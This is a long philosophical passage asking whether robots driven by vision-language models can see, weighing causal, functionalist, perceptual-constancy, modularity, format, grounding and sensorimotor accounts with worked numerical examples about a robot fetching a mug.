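These are the kinds of dependence that each design makes possible, and experiments have to show how far particular models achieve them. The words are also only evidence of the visual state, which is what Lewis requires to depend on the scene. That state could change while the sentence stayed the same, as it might in a person who had stopped trusting her eyes.

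A robot that sees should stop reporting a mug when its lens is covered. If it still says "I see a red mug", it may nonetheless have seen the mug when the lens was clear, because darkness might be for this robot what the laser is for us, a condition under which the system breaks down. But the failure is a bad sign, because it means the request alone can produce the sentence. If the request would also have produced it with a bowl on the counter, the robot's true report is much like the experience of the person with the censor. Le Catt's repair helps little here, because the same weights process the request and the image vectors, so there is no separate censor to describe as idle.

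Next, someone disconnects the camera and feeds in an image of the counter from yesterday. There was a red mug on it then and there is one now, so the robot's answer, "I see a red mug," matches what is there. Lewis has a parallel case, in which visual memory makes a person hallucinate a scene from long ago. The old scene caused the experience and matches it, but it isn't the scene before the person's eyes. The robot likewise doesn't see the counter, and taking the mug away wouldn't change its answer. The processing inside it may still be exactly what it would be with a live camera, so on this account examining the networks alone could never establish that the robot sees. If the image came live from a camera in the next room, it would be less clear whether the robot saw, because Lewis also leaves open whether someone can see a scene that isn't before their eyes.

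The tester needs to change the scene, not merely record how often the robot's words are right, because the words can match a scene that didn't cause them. Lewis imagines a computer that predicts someone's random hallucinations a few seconds ahead and lights up a screen to match them. The experience always matches the screen, but neither causes the other, because both result from earlier states of the person's brain. Similarly, if a demonstrator knew what a blind robot was going to say and arranged the counter to match, everything the robot said would be correct.

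### Thermostats and automatic doors

If seeing, or perceiving more generally, is a matter of having states with the right causes and effects, then thermostats and automatic doors seem to qualify. A thermostat is in a state that varies with the temperature of the room and switches on the heating, and an automatic door opens when somebody approaches. Most people take this as a reason to reject the view. Armstrong himself made a similar comparison in his account of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called his theory a "thermometer model" because, on this theory, a belief amounts to knowledge when it has the same lawlike connection to a fact as a thermometer's reading has to the temperature.

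Limited discrimination can't be the whole reason such devices don't seem to see. The door sorts all possible scenes into two classes, which puts it far below normal sight on Lewis's scale. But a light sensor with a thousand settings distinguishes a thousand levels of brightness, and we are no more tempted to say that it sees. Adding settings improves the connection between the world and the sensor's state, but the deficiency seems to lie in what that state does.

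Godfrey-Smith criticises Armstrong's formula for tying each mental state to a sort of behaviour that the state is apt to cause. The formula therefore has the same trouble as behaviourism with people like Gene, who believes it is raining but leaves his umbrella at home. It fits beliefs badly, but it fits a thermostat very well, because a low reading is apt to turn on the heating and does nothing else.

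Armstrong partly saw this. He wrote that a baby who can perceive the difference between a green and a blue block needn't do anything about it, but is in a position to sort the blocks if it wants to. He compared perception to acquiring the key to a door that one may never open. Godfrey-Smith thinks that this abandons the original formula, and that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already done better in 1926. Ramsey proposed, as an approximation, that people choose the action with the highest expected value, given the strength of their beliefs and how much they value the possible outcomes.

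On Ramsey's model, even a small choice, such as how far to walk out of one's way to ask for directions, can reveal a person's degree of belief. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.8 that the red thing is the mug. A correct fetch is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. Grasping at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Driving round the table for a view that settles whether the thing is the mug raises this to 0.8 × 10 = 8, minus a penalty for the drive, so the robot should look again if the penalty is less than 1. If the probability is 0.95, the two values are 9.25 and 9.5 before the penalty, so the drive is worth making only if the penalty is less than 0.25.

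A functionalist can therefore ask for much more than a reliable switch. The state that the mug produces should be available for whatever the system is doing. It should leave a memory, so that the robot can go back to the sink for the mug after a tea towel has covered it. It should enter into plans and combine with other information to produce actions that nobody paired with it in advance. A thermostat does none of this. Some functionalists would also require perceptual constancy, which concerns how the state represents the mug rather than how the system uses the state.

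By this standard the robots do moderately well. PaLM-E can use its image vectors to answer a question about the handle or to choose the next step. SayCan even has something of Ramsey's structure, since it multiplies the chance that a skill will succeed by a score for how well the skill serves the instruction. Memory is weaker, since much of what these systems retain from earlier in a task is text in the input. An instruction supplied by someone else takes the place of desire. A functionalist needn't mind where a goal comes from, but a single instruction is a poor substitute for the many competing wants that allow a human belief to have such varied effects.

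Enriching the role in this way leaves no obvious place to draw the line, and a critic may suspect that functionalists keep adding conditions until they exclude the thermostat but include the robot they favour. The best defence is probably that memory and flexible action also distinguish believers from switches in the case of animals, so the conditions weren't invented for robots. Lewis's tolerance of borderline cases also suits the view, since there may be no fact about exactly how much flexibility is enough.

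### Which part of the robot sees

So far "the robot" has meant whatever does the seeing, but that could be the vision encoder, the language model or the whole machine. Theories of human vision disagree on a similar point. Noë and Thompson (2002), in *Vision and Mind*, describe an orthodox view that perception is a process in which the brain, or some specialised subsystem of it, builds representations from sensory signals. The psychologist James Gibson held instead that perception is an act of the whole animal as it explores its surroundings.

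A functionalist can look for the system that contains the complete role. The encoder has states that vary with the scene, but it doesn't remember the mug or want it fetched, so it no more sees than a retina does. The language model in a caption pipeline can use information about the mug, but gets it from a caption. Even so, Lewis's description of visual experience is undemanding enough that a caption might satisfy it, since the caption varies with the scene and the model's conclusions vary with the caption. To exclude captions, a functionalist has to require that the state be richer than any one statement, so that the system can form beliefs that no other component has already put into words. Image vectors meet that requirement much better than captions do.

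In every design, the whole robot is the strongest candidate for what sees, since it includes both the camera and whatever uses the camera's signal. This fits Armstrong's definition, in which a mental state is a state of the *person*. We say that a woman sees the mug, not that her visual cortex does, though she needs the cortex to see. The parts don't have to be in one place. The language model might run in a distant data centre and exchange signals with the robot by radio, an arrangement that Lewis found less convincing than equipment carried in a knapsack but still good enough. One set of weights might serve a hundred robots in a hundred kitchens at once. It would be more natural to count a hundred perceivers that share a design than to say that the weights saw all the counters.

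In some of the Inner Monologue experiments, a person answered the language model's questions about the scene, so the visual system did have a part with a will of its own. Lewis allows such parts in devices that produce visual experience, but someone who replies in sentences is doing what the deaf man's informant does. If anything there saw the objects, the person did.

The robot with two models is harder to classify. If someone fed yesterday's image to the talking model alone, it could output "red mug" while the action model, using a live camera, found only a bowl. One part of the machine would then pass Lewis's test and another would fail it. A functionalist could describe this as two modest perceivers in one body, or as a single perceiver whose parts are no longer coordinated. The better description seems to depend on how much the parts can correct each other. A reasoning model such as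 Gemini Robotics ER 2 tracks the task's progress on video, so if the gripper closes on the kettle by mistake, the model may detect the error and send a new instruction. If one model only sent the other a single command at the start, there would be little reason to attribute both the words and the grasp to one subject.

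## Perception as distinct from sensing and from thinking

A thermostat does too little with its readings to meet the requirements of memory and flexible action. Some philosophers also put requirements on the visual state itself. It must represent something in the surroundings, which a mere signal doesn't do, and it must be a perception of that thing, not yet a thought about it. These philosophers want to know where in the four stages between light and speech registration becomes perception, and where perception becomes cognition.

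### Perceptual constancy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge uses perceptual constancy to distinguish perception from sensory registration. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, perceptual constancy is a capacity to represent a thing or property as the same while the signal at the sensor changes considerably.

Suppose the mug is 8 centimetres wide and the robot's camera has a focal length equivalent to 500 pixels. The width of the mug in the image is

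w = f · W / Z

where f is the focal length, W the real width and Z the distance. At one metre, w is 500 × 0.08 / 1, or 40 pixels. At two metres it is 20. A state that merely registers the signal halves along with the image. In a system with size constancy, some state stands for a width of 8 centimetres both times.

The 20 pixels alone don't determine that width. A toy cup 4 centimetres wide at one metre and a pot 16 centimetres wide at four metres produce the same 20 pixels. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem. On his account, visual systems solve it with automatic processes that favour the causes most likely in the creature's environment. The creature needn't know any optics, because these processes conform to principles that its visual system doesn't represent, much as the solar system conforms to Kepler's laws without representing them.

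Such a process can go wrong. If the robot estimates distance from where an object seems to touch the counter, it may misjudge a mug on a glass shelf. If it took the mug to be one metre away when it was two, it would represent the mug as 4 centimetres wide, which is an error about the mug. For Burge, a state is a perception when we need this kind of accuracy and error to explain it. We can also call a thermostat's reading "wrong", but that doesn't help explain what the thermostat does.

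He also distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. An animal whose predator alarm goes off too often might be fitter as a result, if the extra running made it stronger. Similarly, a robot that overestimated the width of every mug by a centimetre might knock fewer over, so a high score for fetching doesn't establish that its visual states are accurate.

On Burge's account, perceptual systems represent only a small range of properties, such as shape, brightness and colour. Representing something as a piano or a teacup requires capacities beyond perception. So the robot might perceive a red, rounded body of a certain size but need more than perception to represent it as a mug.

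One could test a machine for size constancy by showing it the mug at one metre and at two, and then the toy cup at one metre. The relevant state should stay the same for the mug at both distances, but differ between the far mug and the toy cup, although both are 20 pixels wide. The word "mug" is poor evidence, since the robot might use it for all three, and a gripper that opens fully for everything is poor evidence too. A gripper that opened slightly wider than each object would be better evidence, at least about the network that steers it. The pixel grid can't pass this test, so the lower boundary of perception in the robot lies somewhere after the sensor, in the vision encoder or in whatever uses its output.

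### Objections to constancy as the test

Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, argue that constancy isn't necessary. Their example is seeing distance by convergence, the inward turn of the eyes towards the point they fixate. Suppose the robot has two cameras 6 centimetres apart, both turned towards a mug straight ahead. The angle θ between their lines of sight satisfies

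tan(θ/2) = 0.03 / Z

which gives about 3.4 degrees at one metre and 1.7 degrees at two. Geometry then fixes the distance, with no assumptions about what kitchens are usually like. Burge counts this as perception and speaks of "distance constancy", because the distance comes out the same for a red circle and a blue square. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists recognise no such constancy. An image mixes size with distance, and size constancy separates them, but here there is nothing to separate. If any stability would do, someone who still tasted the juniper in slightly diluted gin would have a constancy as well.

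A robot that estimates distance from a single image has to make assumptions of the kind Burge describes, while one with a laser rangefinder hardly needs them. If perception required such assumptions, giving a robot a better sensor could turn its perception of distance into mere registration, which seems backwards.

Constancy is also not clearly sufficient for perception. A fruit fly turns to follow a moving scene, but its own turning also shifts the scene across its eyes, so it has to tell the two kinds of movement apart. It can plausibly do this with information about the commands it sends to its muscles. A robot can do the same by subtracting the rotation of its neck motor from the shift in its image. This simple calculation gives direction constancy from data the system already has. Burge seems to deny that such cases are genuine constancies, and Ganson and colleagues find this ad hoc.

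They also follow Dretske in asking whether the content of a state helps explain behaviour. A rat that has learned to find treats near white walls will stop looking there once the treats stop. An animal with a fixed response would keep responding the same way whatever its visual state had come to indicate, even if a constancy mechanism produced that state. The kitchen robot falls between the two, because training shaped its responses according to what its images indicated, but it can't revise its weights while it works.

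Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, compare constancy with shivering. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, but it can occur when the body isn't. They see no reason why tracking something further away should turn a fallible indicator into a representation. They argue that something is subject to a standard of accuracy in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it falls short. A constancy mechanism can't do this on its own, just as a window that ought to be shut can't shut itself, though the mechanism may contribute to representation within a larger system. A robot that detects that its gripper has missed and looks again comes closer to meeting their requirement.

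Part of the difficulty is that nobody has settled what constancies are. Schulte (2021), in *The nature of perceptual constancies*, argues that the standard definitions don't give a clear and substantive account, and builds a general one from the paradigm examples. Adams and Maher quote an example he used earlier, in which frogs respond to the real size of an object. Frogs usually ignore small spots on the retina that come from large, distant objects, and respond to large spots that come from small objects close by. Neurologists had once thought that cells in the frog's retina triggered feeding whenever a small dark spot moved across it. According to Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Schulte uses constancies to explain why visual states represent objects and not the light that reaches the eye. Balthazar thinks colour is a problem for this proposal.

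*On Perceptual Constancy* reports that people don't usually attain full constancy for spatial properties or colour either, so it would be unfair to demand it of a robot. If a state merely followed the image, the represented width of the mug would fall from 8 centimetres to 4 at two metres. A robot whose represented width fell only to 7 would be three quarters of the way to full constancy.

As Adams and Maher read him, Burge also requires sensory states to have an evolved biological function. No robot literally meets this condition, so anyone applying his test to a robot has to accept a function that comes from training or design instead.

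### States that beliefs can't alter

A state could have constancy and still depend heavily on reasoning. For example, someone might work out the width of a distant mug from its catalogue listing. We therefore also need a way to tell perception from thought.

Jerry Fodor proposed in 1983 that modules carry out perception. *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (Block, 2023) summarizes a module as fast, automatic, limited to one kind of information, and without access to the rest of the mind. The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates this lack of access, because the two lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

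One can test whether a machine's visual state is independent of what the machine has been told by keeping the image fixed and changing the instructions. PaLM-E's vision encoder passes this test because it receives only the image. It produces the same 256 vectors whether the instructions ask for the mug or state that the counter is empty.

Human vision may be less isolated from thought. *Border Disputes* (Clarke and Beck, 2023) describes experiments in which knowledge of an object's usual colour seemed to make an orange heart look redder and a grey banana look yellow, though other researchers contest such findings. Some defenders of modules have relaxed the requirement of isolation. E. J. Green allows thought to shift a value that vision already represents, such as how yellow a banana looks, but not to add a new dimension, such as the variety of banana. Jake Quilty-Dunn holds that a module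 draws only on its own store of information, so attention can change what it processes without giving it access to beliefs.

A more serious problem is that isolation from belief isn't special to perception. Clarke and Beck point to systems for mental arithmetic and navigation that may also be modular. In the robot, the program that converts movement tokens into distances and angles is as isolated as the vision encoder, and nobody would say it perceives. Fodor's test can show that a process doesn't depend on the robot's other information, but not that the process is visual.

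### States that need a present stimulus

Jacob Beck (2018) distinguishes perception from thinking by whether a state is stimulus-dependent, meaning that present stimulation of the senses causally sustains it. When we close our eyes, we stop seeing Times Square, but we can go on thinking about it. To apply this criterion to a robot, we can cover its camera lens and check which internal states disappear.

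The result depends on timing. Once PaLM-E has turned an image into vectors, they stay in its input while it produces the next instruction. If someone covers the lens halfway through, the vectors remain, so on a strict reading the language model is working from a very recent visual memory. Burge raises a similar problem about people. Human vision retains a good deal of information for up to half a second after the stimulus has gone, and he finds it unacceptable to classify this as cognition. Beck's defenders could allow a short delay, but they would need to justify its length on principle. PaLM-E produces one instruction per second in its tabletop tasks, so a one-second limit might count all its visual states as perception, while a half-second limit would exclude them for part of every cycle.

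Hallucinations are also a problem for the idea that perception depends on a stimulus, since they seem perceptual but need no stimulus. Beck answers that they come from capacities that depend on a stimulus when they work properly, so they still count as perceptual, just as a missed shot in basketball is still a shot.

Stimulus-control alone is too broad a criterion for perception. If an object recogniser updates the list "red mug, sponge, kettle" several times a second, the camera sustains both the list and whatever the language model infers from it, so both would count as perception. *Perception needs modular stimulus-control* (2023) therefore adds a modest form of modularity to the criterion, and objects to an account on which processes that use knowledge of grammar would be perceptual. A language model reading a caption uses such knowledge and can also draw on anything else in its input,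 so the combined test would probably exclude it but include the vision encoder.

### Perception as a matter of format

Block thinks perception differs from cognition in format, the structure of the representation, as opposed to content, which is how it represents the world as being. He argues that perception is by nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, while cognition can have these properties but doesn't have to. He accepts that thought often influences perception, so his account doesn't require strict modules.

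Iconic representations resemble maps or pictures. Roughly, differences between them mirror differences between the things they represent. To look for this in a vision encoder, one could show it mugs 6, 8 and 10 centimetres wide, under the same conditions, and check whether the vectors for the 8-centimetre mug lie between those for the other two. The encoder's output seems well suited to pass this test because it keeps a grid of positions and its values can change by tiny amounts as the mug turns or grows.

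In PaLM-E, a vector that represents part of an image can vary almost continuously, but a vector that represents a word must be one of those in the model's vocabulary, which has no series of intermediate words between "mug" and "bowl". If images and words differ in format when they enter the language model, the difference is therefore in how their numbers vary with the world.

However, an encoder may lose differences that people can see. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) discusses research on CLIP, a widely used encoder trained to match images with text. CLIP gives nearly the same output for some pairs of images that people can easily tell apart, so the mirroring fails for those pairs. Other encoders may not have this problem, and networks trained on images without any language now match or beat CLIP on questions about pictures.

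A nonpropositional representation has no logical form. As Clarke and Beck illustrate, one can't perceive that a handkerchief is not red, or that it is either red or blue. Image vectors probably have no logical form either. When the mug is missing, the encoder produces vectors for a bare counter, and the language model has to infer that there is no mug. A researcher could test this by looking for a part of the encoder's output that negates whatever it combines with.

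The third condition is harder to apply. Block defines a concept as a representation that provides a way of thinking about something and plays a role in propositional thought or reasoning. By this definition, a state that only sorts shapes is nonconceptual. He argues from research on infants that people perceive colours before they can normally use colour concepts. The encoder doesn't reason, so its vectors are nonconceptual when it outputs them. But a language model immediately uses them to plan and answer questions. The vectors may then become concepts, or the language model may form concepts from them, as a person does from a photograph.

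Human vision may not fit Block's description either. In an experiment by Gordon and Irwin, which Clarke and Beck describe, people saw the words "apple" and "bread" on two objects. The words disappeared, the objects moved and a picture appeared on one of them. People matched a picture of an apple to the earlier word faster when the picture appeared on the object that had carried that word. Quilty-Dunn concludes that vision attaches concepts such as "apple" to the objects it tracks. Block's defenders can answer that the mental records of these tracked objects aren't perceptual. They can also follow Burge, who compares a perception to the phrase "that red spherical body", which attributes properties to a thing without stating anything.

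Others object that thought can be iconic too. In *Between Perception and Thought*, Beck argues that some cognition has the same format as perception, and that Block has therefore only separated propositional thought from everything below it. A robot that planned with stored images would raise this problem, because its plans might have the right format for perception even with the camera switched off.

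Block's practical markers of perception may not transfer to machines. One is adaptation, a change in how things look after long exposure. *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that people can tell at a glance that a necklace is expensive but don't adapt to expensiveness. Block takes this as evidence that they judge expensiveness rather than see it. He also thinks there could be perceivers that never adapt, so a robot's failure to adapt wouldn't show that it can't perceive. His evidence is about actual creatures, mostly their vision, and he is less certain about robots.

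### When image vectors meet words

Once the image vectors enter the language model, each layer can mix them with information from the text. How much the text can change them depends partly on the order of the input. In many language models, the vector at each position can draw only on earlier positions. If the image comes before the request, the request can't alter the vectors at the image positions, so they pass Fodor's test even deep inside the model. Text placed before the image, such as "the counter is empty", can alter them. Other models let the image and the instruction influence each other in both directions. Rearranging a prompt can therefore move one border between perception and cognition, which makes it hard to believe that this border marks a deep difference in the robot.

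Xie and Alanwar tested what happens when words and images conflict. They recoloured objects in photographs, for instance making a banana purple, and asked six vision-language models for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object" inside a box. When the object had a typical colour, naming it reduced the models' probability of giving the colour in the image by 0.04 to 0.09. The models still gave the colour in the image for 64 to 79% of the clear photographs. As the researchers removed more of the colour from the photographs, the relative effect of the name grew in five of the six models.

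As in the dispute over the grey banana, the question is whether the word changed the visual state or only the answer. In a machine, researchers can check by looking inside. Xie and Alanwar cite one study in which models encoded the image correctly but lost the information when they weighed it against their expectations. Another traced the effect to a few components in late layers. If these results hold generally, the models have an accurate visual state when they give the wrong answer, and the error is closer to a mistaken judgement than to an illusion.

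In another of their experiments, the models had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line. They received an image of it and a sentence giving a range, and the two disagreed slightly. An ideal observer would give more weight to the more reliable source. If the errors of both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations σ<sub>I</sub> for the image and σ<sub>T</sub> for the text, the image should receive the weight

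(1/σ<sub>I</sub><sup>2</sup>) / (1/σ<sub>I</sub><sup>2</sup> + 1/σ<sub>T</sub><sup>2</sup>)

An image with half the error of the sentence would get a weight of 0.8. In their main comparison, Xie and Alanwar instead treated every value in the stated range as equally likely. The models gave the image more weight when they should have, but the weight rose only 11 to 82% as steeply as the ideal. Between 39 and 78% of the answers repeated the midpoint of the range. A model can therefore average a weight of 0.3 on the image by copying the text most of the time and reading the image otherwise. This looks more like switching between two sources than blending them into one estimate. The weights also changed with the wording of the prompt. Four of the six models share a language model family, so other models may behave differently.

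Some of what a language model does can still count as perceptual on the account in O'Callaghan's *An adverbialist approach to the perception-cognition distinction*. He distinguishes perception from cognition by how a system exercises its capacities, and one capacity can belong to both. The weights that help a language model represent a mug in an image may also help it represent a mug in a story. The model would exercise this capacity perceptually when the current image sustains the representation, and cognitively when the text alone does. To tell which is happening, a researcher can change the image while keeping the words fixed, then do the reverse, and record which internal states change, though many will probably respond to both.

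Dividing the language model this way seems better than looking for a layer where perception stops. Whether a state counts as perception or thought then depends on what sustains it on a given occasion, and a single answer can draw on both kinds of state. In "I see a red mug", for example, "red" might come from the image and "mug" largely from the request.

Xie and Alanwar themselves recommend a different design, in which a model uses language for input and output but not in its internal representations. One of their reasons is that people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's minds. A robot with this design could keep its visual states apart from words until it had to speak, which would make the upper boundary easier to find. But people would find the robot's reasoning harder to check, because less of it would be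 in a language they can read.

### The view that there is no sharp border

Andy Clark, Gary Lupyan and Nicholas Shea doubt that there is a real border between perception and thinking even in people. One reason, as Clarke and Beck explain, is that some states are hard to classify, such as the immediate impression that one ball made another move, or that there are about twenty dots on a screen. Another reason comes from theories such as predictive processing, according to which expectations and incoming signals interact throughout the brain.

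Some experiments on language fit this view. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Xie and Alanwar describe a study in which Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when the blues fell on opposite sides of that boundary. The advantage disappeared when the speakers had to do a verbal task at the same time. Word categories thus seem to affect people while they are telling colours apart, though this study alone can't show whether the categories change how the blues look or only how quickly people decide.

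Perception and thinking can interact and still be distinct. Fiona Macpherson notes that the interactions in these theories may be among brain states the person can't access, rather than between what she believes and what she perceives. A blurred border can also separate two things. Canada and the United States are different countries even if nothing settles which one a particular pebble belongs to. Clarke and Beck think the best reason to give up the border would be that every attempt to draw it had failed, and they don't think that has happened yet.

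If there is no border between perception and thought, the mixing of words and images inside a language model is no reason to deny that the robot perceives, because something similar happens in us. But it would also be a mistake to insist that the robot either saw the mug or inferred it. We could still ask how much of its answer depends on the current image, and that might differ for the mug's colour, its size and the fact that it is a mug.

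## What a body adds

Anyone can send a vision-language model a photograph of a kitchen counter and ask what is on it. The kitchen robot might run on the same weights, but its images come from a camera it can turn, so its movements partly determine what it receives next. Some philosophers think this kind of link between movement and input gives a machine's words their meaning. Others think seeing is exploring with one's eyes, so a model that only receives photographs couldn't see at all. Their critics reply that a system can think, and perhaps even see, with very little body.

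### Searle inside the robot

The philosopher John Searle started much of this debate in 1980 with his Chinese room argument. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese about a story. He matches the shapes to the rules, copies out the shapes they specify and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

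According to the "robot reply" to the Chinese room argument, the computer fails to understand because it is confined to a room. It would understand if it were inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it did something much like perceiving and moving about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains the idea behind the reply: an agent's causal relations to the things its symbols stand for ground those symbols in the outside world.

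Searle thinks anyone who makes the robot reply already concedes that there is more to thinking than manipulating symbols, since the reply adds a causal relation to the world. He also thinks this addition doesn't produce understanding. Suppose he sits inside the robot with his rulebook. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He still follows the rules and understands no more than before. Searle also denies that the robot as a whole understands anything.

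If Searle did the job of the kitchen robot's processor, he would receive 256 lists of numbers for each image, multiply and add following the rulebook, and hand out the tokens for "I see a red mug". He wouldn't have seen a mug, but a functionalist who says that the robot sees is talking about the whole machine. Searle's usual answer is that he could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. That answer is weaker here, because the camera and the arm would still be outside his head.

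Jerry Fodor's commentary, *Searle on what only brains can do*, appeared in the same year. Fodor agreed that running a program isn't sufficient, but he thought the right causal links between the symbols and things in the world would be. Searle replied with a dilemma. Suppose egg foo yung causes its symbol to appear in the room. If this is only a fact about the symbol and the dish, the man in the room can handle the symbol without learning what it means. If the link does teach him the meaning, then what matters is his understanding, which still has to be explained.

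The first half of the dilemma seems to require too much. Searle says that to interpret the symbol, the man would need some awareness of its relation to the dish. But a small child sees a mug without knowing how light connects it to her eyes, so a lack of such awareness can't be what keeps the robot from seeing. Searle would answer that the child's brain supplies the content by its own biological powers.

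He also holds that seeing depends partly on outside causes. He says that he could have exactly the same visual experience of a tree if he were hallucinating, and that he sees the tree only if it is among the causes of the experience. He disputes that the robot has an inner state that is about anything. In the functional sense of perception, a state's causes and effects determine whether it is about anything, which is close to what Fodor suggested. But Fodor couldn't say which causal links are the right ones, which is the harder problem.

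### Grounding words in what the camera delivers

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a more specific proposal in 1990. It addressed what he called the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a machine could come to mean anything to the machine itself. In a dictionary, for example, the entry for "mug" mentions a cup and a handle, and the entries for those words mention others. A reader who understood none of the words could go from one definition to the next without learning what any of them meant.

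Harnad's solution starts from two abilities. Discrimination is telling whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how much they differ. Identification is giving one name to all the inputs in a category. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad linked these abilities to two kinds of representation. Iconic representations are analogue versions of the pattern an object projects onto the senses, and categorical ones keep only selected features of these. Neither kind is a symbol, but together they can ground a basic set of symbols, which the system can combine to form the rest. If a robot has grounded "mug" and "lid", it can understand "travel mug" as a mug with a lid before it has come across one.

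Harnad expected neural networks to supply the sensory representations and a symbolic system to do the rest, as Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The kitchen robot has something like both parts, but usually gets them in the opposite order. Its language model first learns from text how people use the word "mug", and engineers add the vision encoder afterwards.

*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) argues that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, and that the indirect grounding words get from other words depends on the direct kind. A text-only model's "mug" is connected to mugs because the people who wrote its training text had seen and held some. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these models get around the grounding problem without solving it, since the text they learn from already has meaning, and that they can only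 subtract from that meaning by making things up.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, report evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They traced how information about the surroundings affects a model's choice of words, and found that the connection is concentrated in the middle layers. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, gather information about the surroundings there and use it to predict the word. The researchers found the same connection in dialogues with images and in two types of network, but not in an older type, the unidirectional LSTM. Nobody had trained the models specifically to ground their words.

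This doesn't really contradict Harnad. The mechanism connects a word to information about a scene already in the input, and it would work the same way whether that information came from a camera or a person's description. But the mechanism does suggest that a language model with a camera could use its images to choose its words, rather than rely only on associations learned from text.

One could test this with a made-up word. Suppose engineers show the robot an unfamiliar kitchen gadget from a few angles and call it a "blick". No text about blicks exists, so the robot can't have learned the meaning from text. If it can then pick out other blicks from new angles, reject things that merely resemble them and put the mug behind the blick when asked, the new word is grounded in roughly Harnad's sense. The robot's understanding of "behind" would still depend heavily on text.

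Others think even this is too little. In *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024) deny that meaning can emerge from associating images with text, or from language models steering robot bodies "as puppets". They imagine someone who can't read Aramaic looking at an Aramaic word. Showing her the object it names helps only if she is already in some way familiar with that object. Otherwise the object is one more thing to interpret. They think a robot needs an active body, experience that builds up over time, and others to share that experience with.

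Incao and colleagues support this with research on people. For example, children get better at locating sounds around age two, when they gain better control of their heads, and learning to play an instrument changes how adults hear music. They also describe a robot that could learn what a metal box is from its weight, texture and temperature and the sound it makes when tapped. These cases show that action shapes perception in people and could enrich it in a robot, but not that perception requires such a history. Similarly, a robot may need to share a social world with people to know what they mean by "mug" without needing to share one to see a mug.

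### Seeing as knowing how the view will change

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed a sensorimotor theory in 2001, according to which seeing is exploring one's surroundings with a practical mastery of how sensory input changes as one moves. They call these regular changes sensorimotor contingencies. Some depend on the eye or camera. When it turns left, everything in the image slides right. Others depend on the object. As the robot drives round the mug, the handle goes out of view and comes back, and as the camera rises, the rim widens from a thin ellipse towards a circle. The perceiver doesn't need to be able to state any of this, just as a cyclist can balance without being able to explain how.

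Movement gives the robot information that a single picture can't. The 8-centimetre mug at two metres and the 4-centimetre toy cup at one metre both appear 20 pixels wide. If the robot rolls forward by 20 centimetres, the mug grows to 500 × 0.08 / 1.8, or about 22 pixels, but the toy cup grows to 500 × 0.04 / 0.8, or 25. In general, if a forward movement d makes an object's image g times as wide, its distance before the movement was

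Z = d · g / (g − 1)

For the toy cup, g is 1.25 and d is 0.2 metres, so Z is one metre. A robot that knows how far it has moved can often measure size and distance this way, without Burge's assumptions about likely causes.

The theory also bears on Searle's position inside the robot. O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers who are controlling an underwater vessel remotely when a sea monster scrambles all the cables. By pulling levers and watching how the readings change, the engineers can work out which signals come from the cameras and which levers steer. Searle assumes that he would never discover that some of his symbols came from a camera. But if he recorded what he handed out and what came in next, he could find that a certain group of symbols always shifted in an orderly way after certain outputs. The engineers already know what a camera is, and Searle could say that he too would be using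 an understanding he brought with him, but the links between output and input still carry more information than he allows.

Mastery of the contingencies alone isn't very demanding. O'Regan and Noë point out that a missile guidance system has it in a limited way, because it is built to respond to how the image of an aeroplane changes as the missile speeds up or turns. For visual awareness, they also require the perceiver to use this mastery in thinking, planning or speaking. So to satisfy the theory, the kitchen robot would need to move its camera, have a record of its own movements, respond correctly to the changes they cause, and use all of this when it plans a reach or answers a question.

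A camera bolted to the wall doesn't meet these conditions, even with live video. Its image changes when someone moves the mug or turns on a light, but nothing the system does changes the image, so it can't master any regularities between its own movements and its input. It also couldn't easily tell whether someone had knocked the camera askew or the counter had slid sideways. A robot arm under the same camera would help somewhat, because the system could push the mug and register the result, but it would master only the changes its arm can cause.

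Some existing robots partly meet the conditions, since they receive joint readings along with their images and correct a reach as they make it. This could be real mastery or a trained response to familiar views. To find out, an engineer might reverse the neck motor without warning, so that a command to turn left turned the camera right. A robot that relied on how its movements change the image should make systematic errors at first. People who wear goggles that reverse or invert the world also make such errors, and adapt over days. Because the robot's weights don't change during use, it could adapt only through its input.

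Another good test would be to feed the robot yesterday's image of the counter. A robot that stood still might be unable to tell that the image was old. But a robot with sensorimotor mastery should register that something was wrong if it turned its head and the counter didn't move across the image.

Splitting the work between two models complicates this. If a reasoning model produces the words "I see a red mug" while an action model controls the joints, most of the mastery may be in the action model. The reasoning model could still have some if it decided where to look, because it would send a command such as "turn left" and then receive the resulting image.

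The usual objection to the theory is that people can see without moving. A paralysed person sees, and people can identify a picture that appears too briefly for them to move their eyes. Defenders can reply that these people have already mastered how views change with movement and don't need to use that mastery at every moment. This seems right, but it weakens the case for a body. If the mastery can persist without movement, a system might also acquire it without moving, by training on videos from other robots' cameras together with records of how those robots moved. Such a system would have the knowledge before it had ever moved, and would lack only the chance to use it.

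### Going to look in the pot

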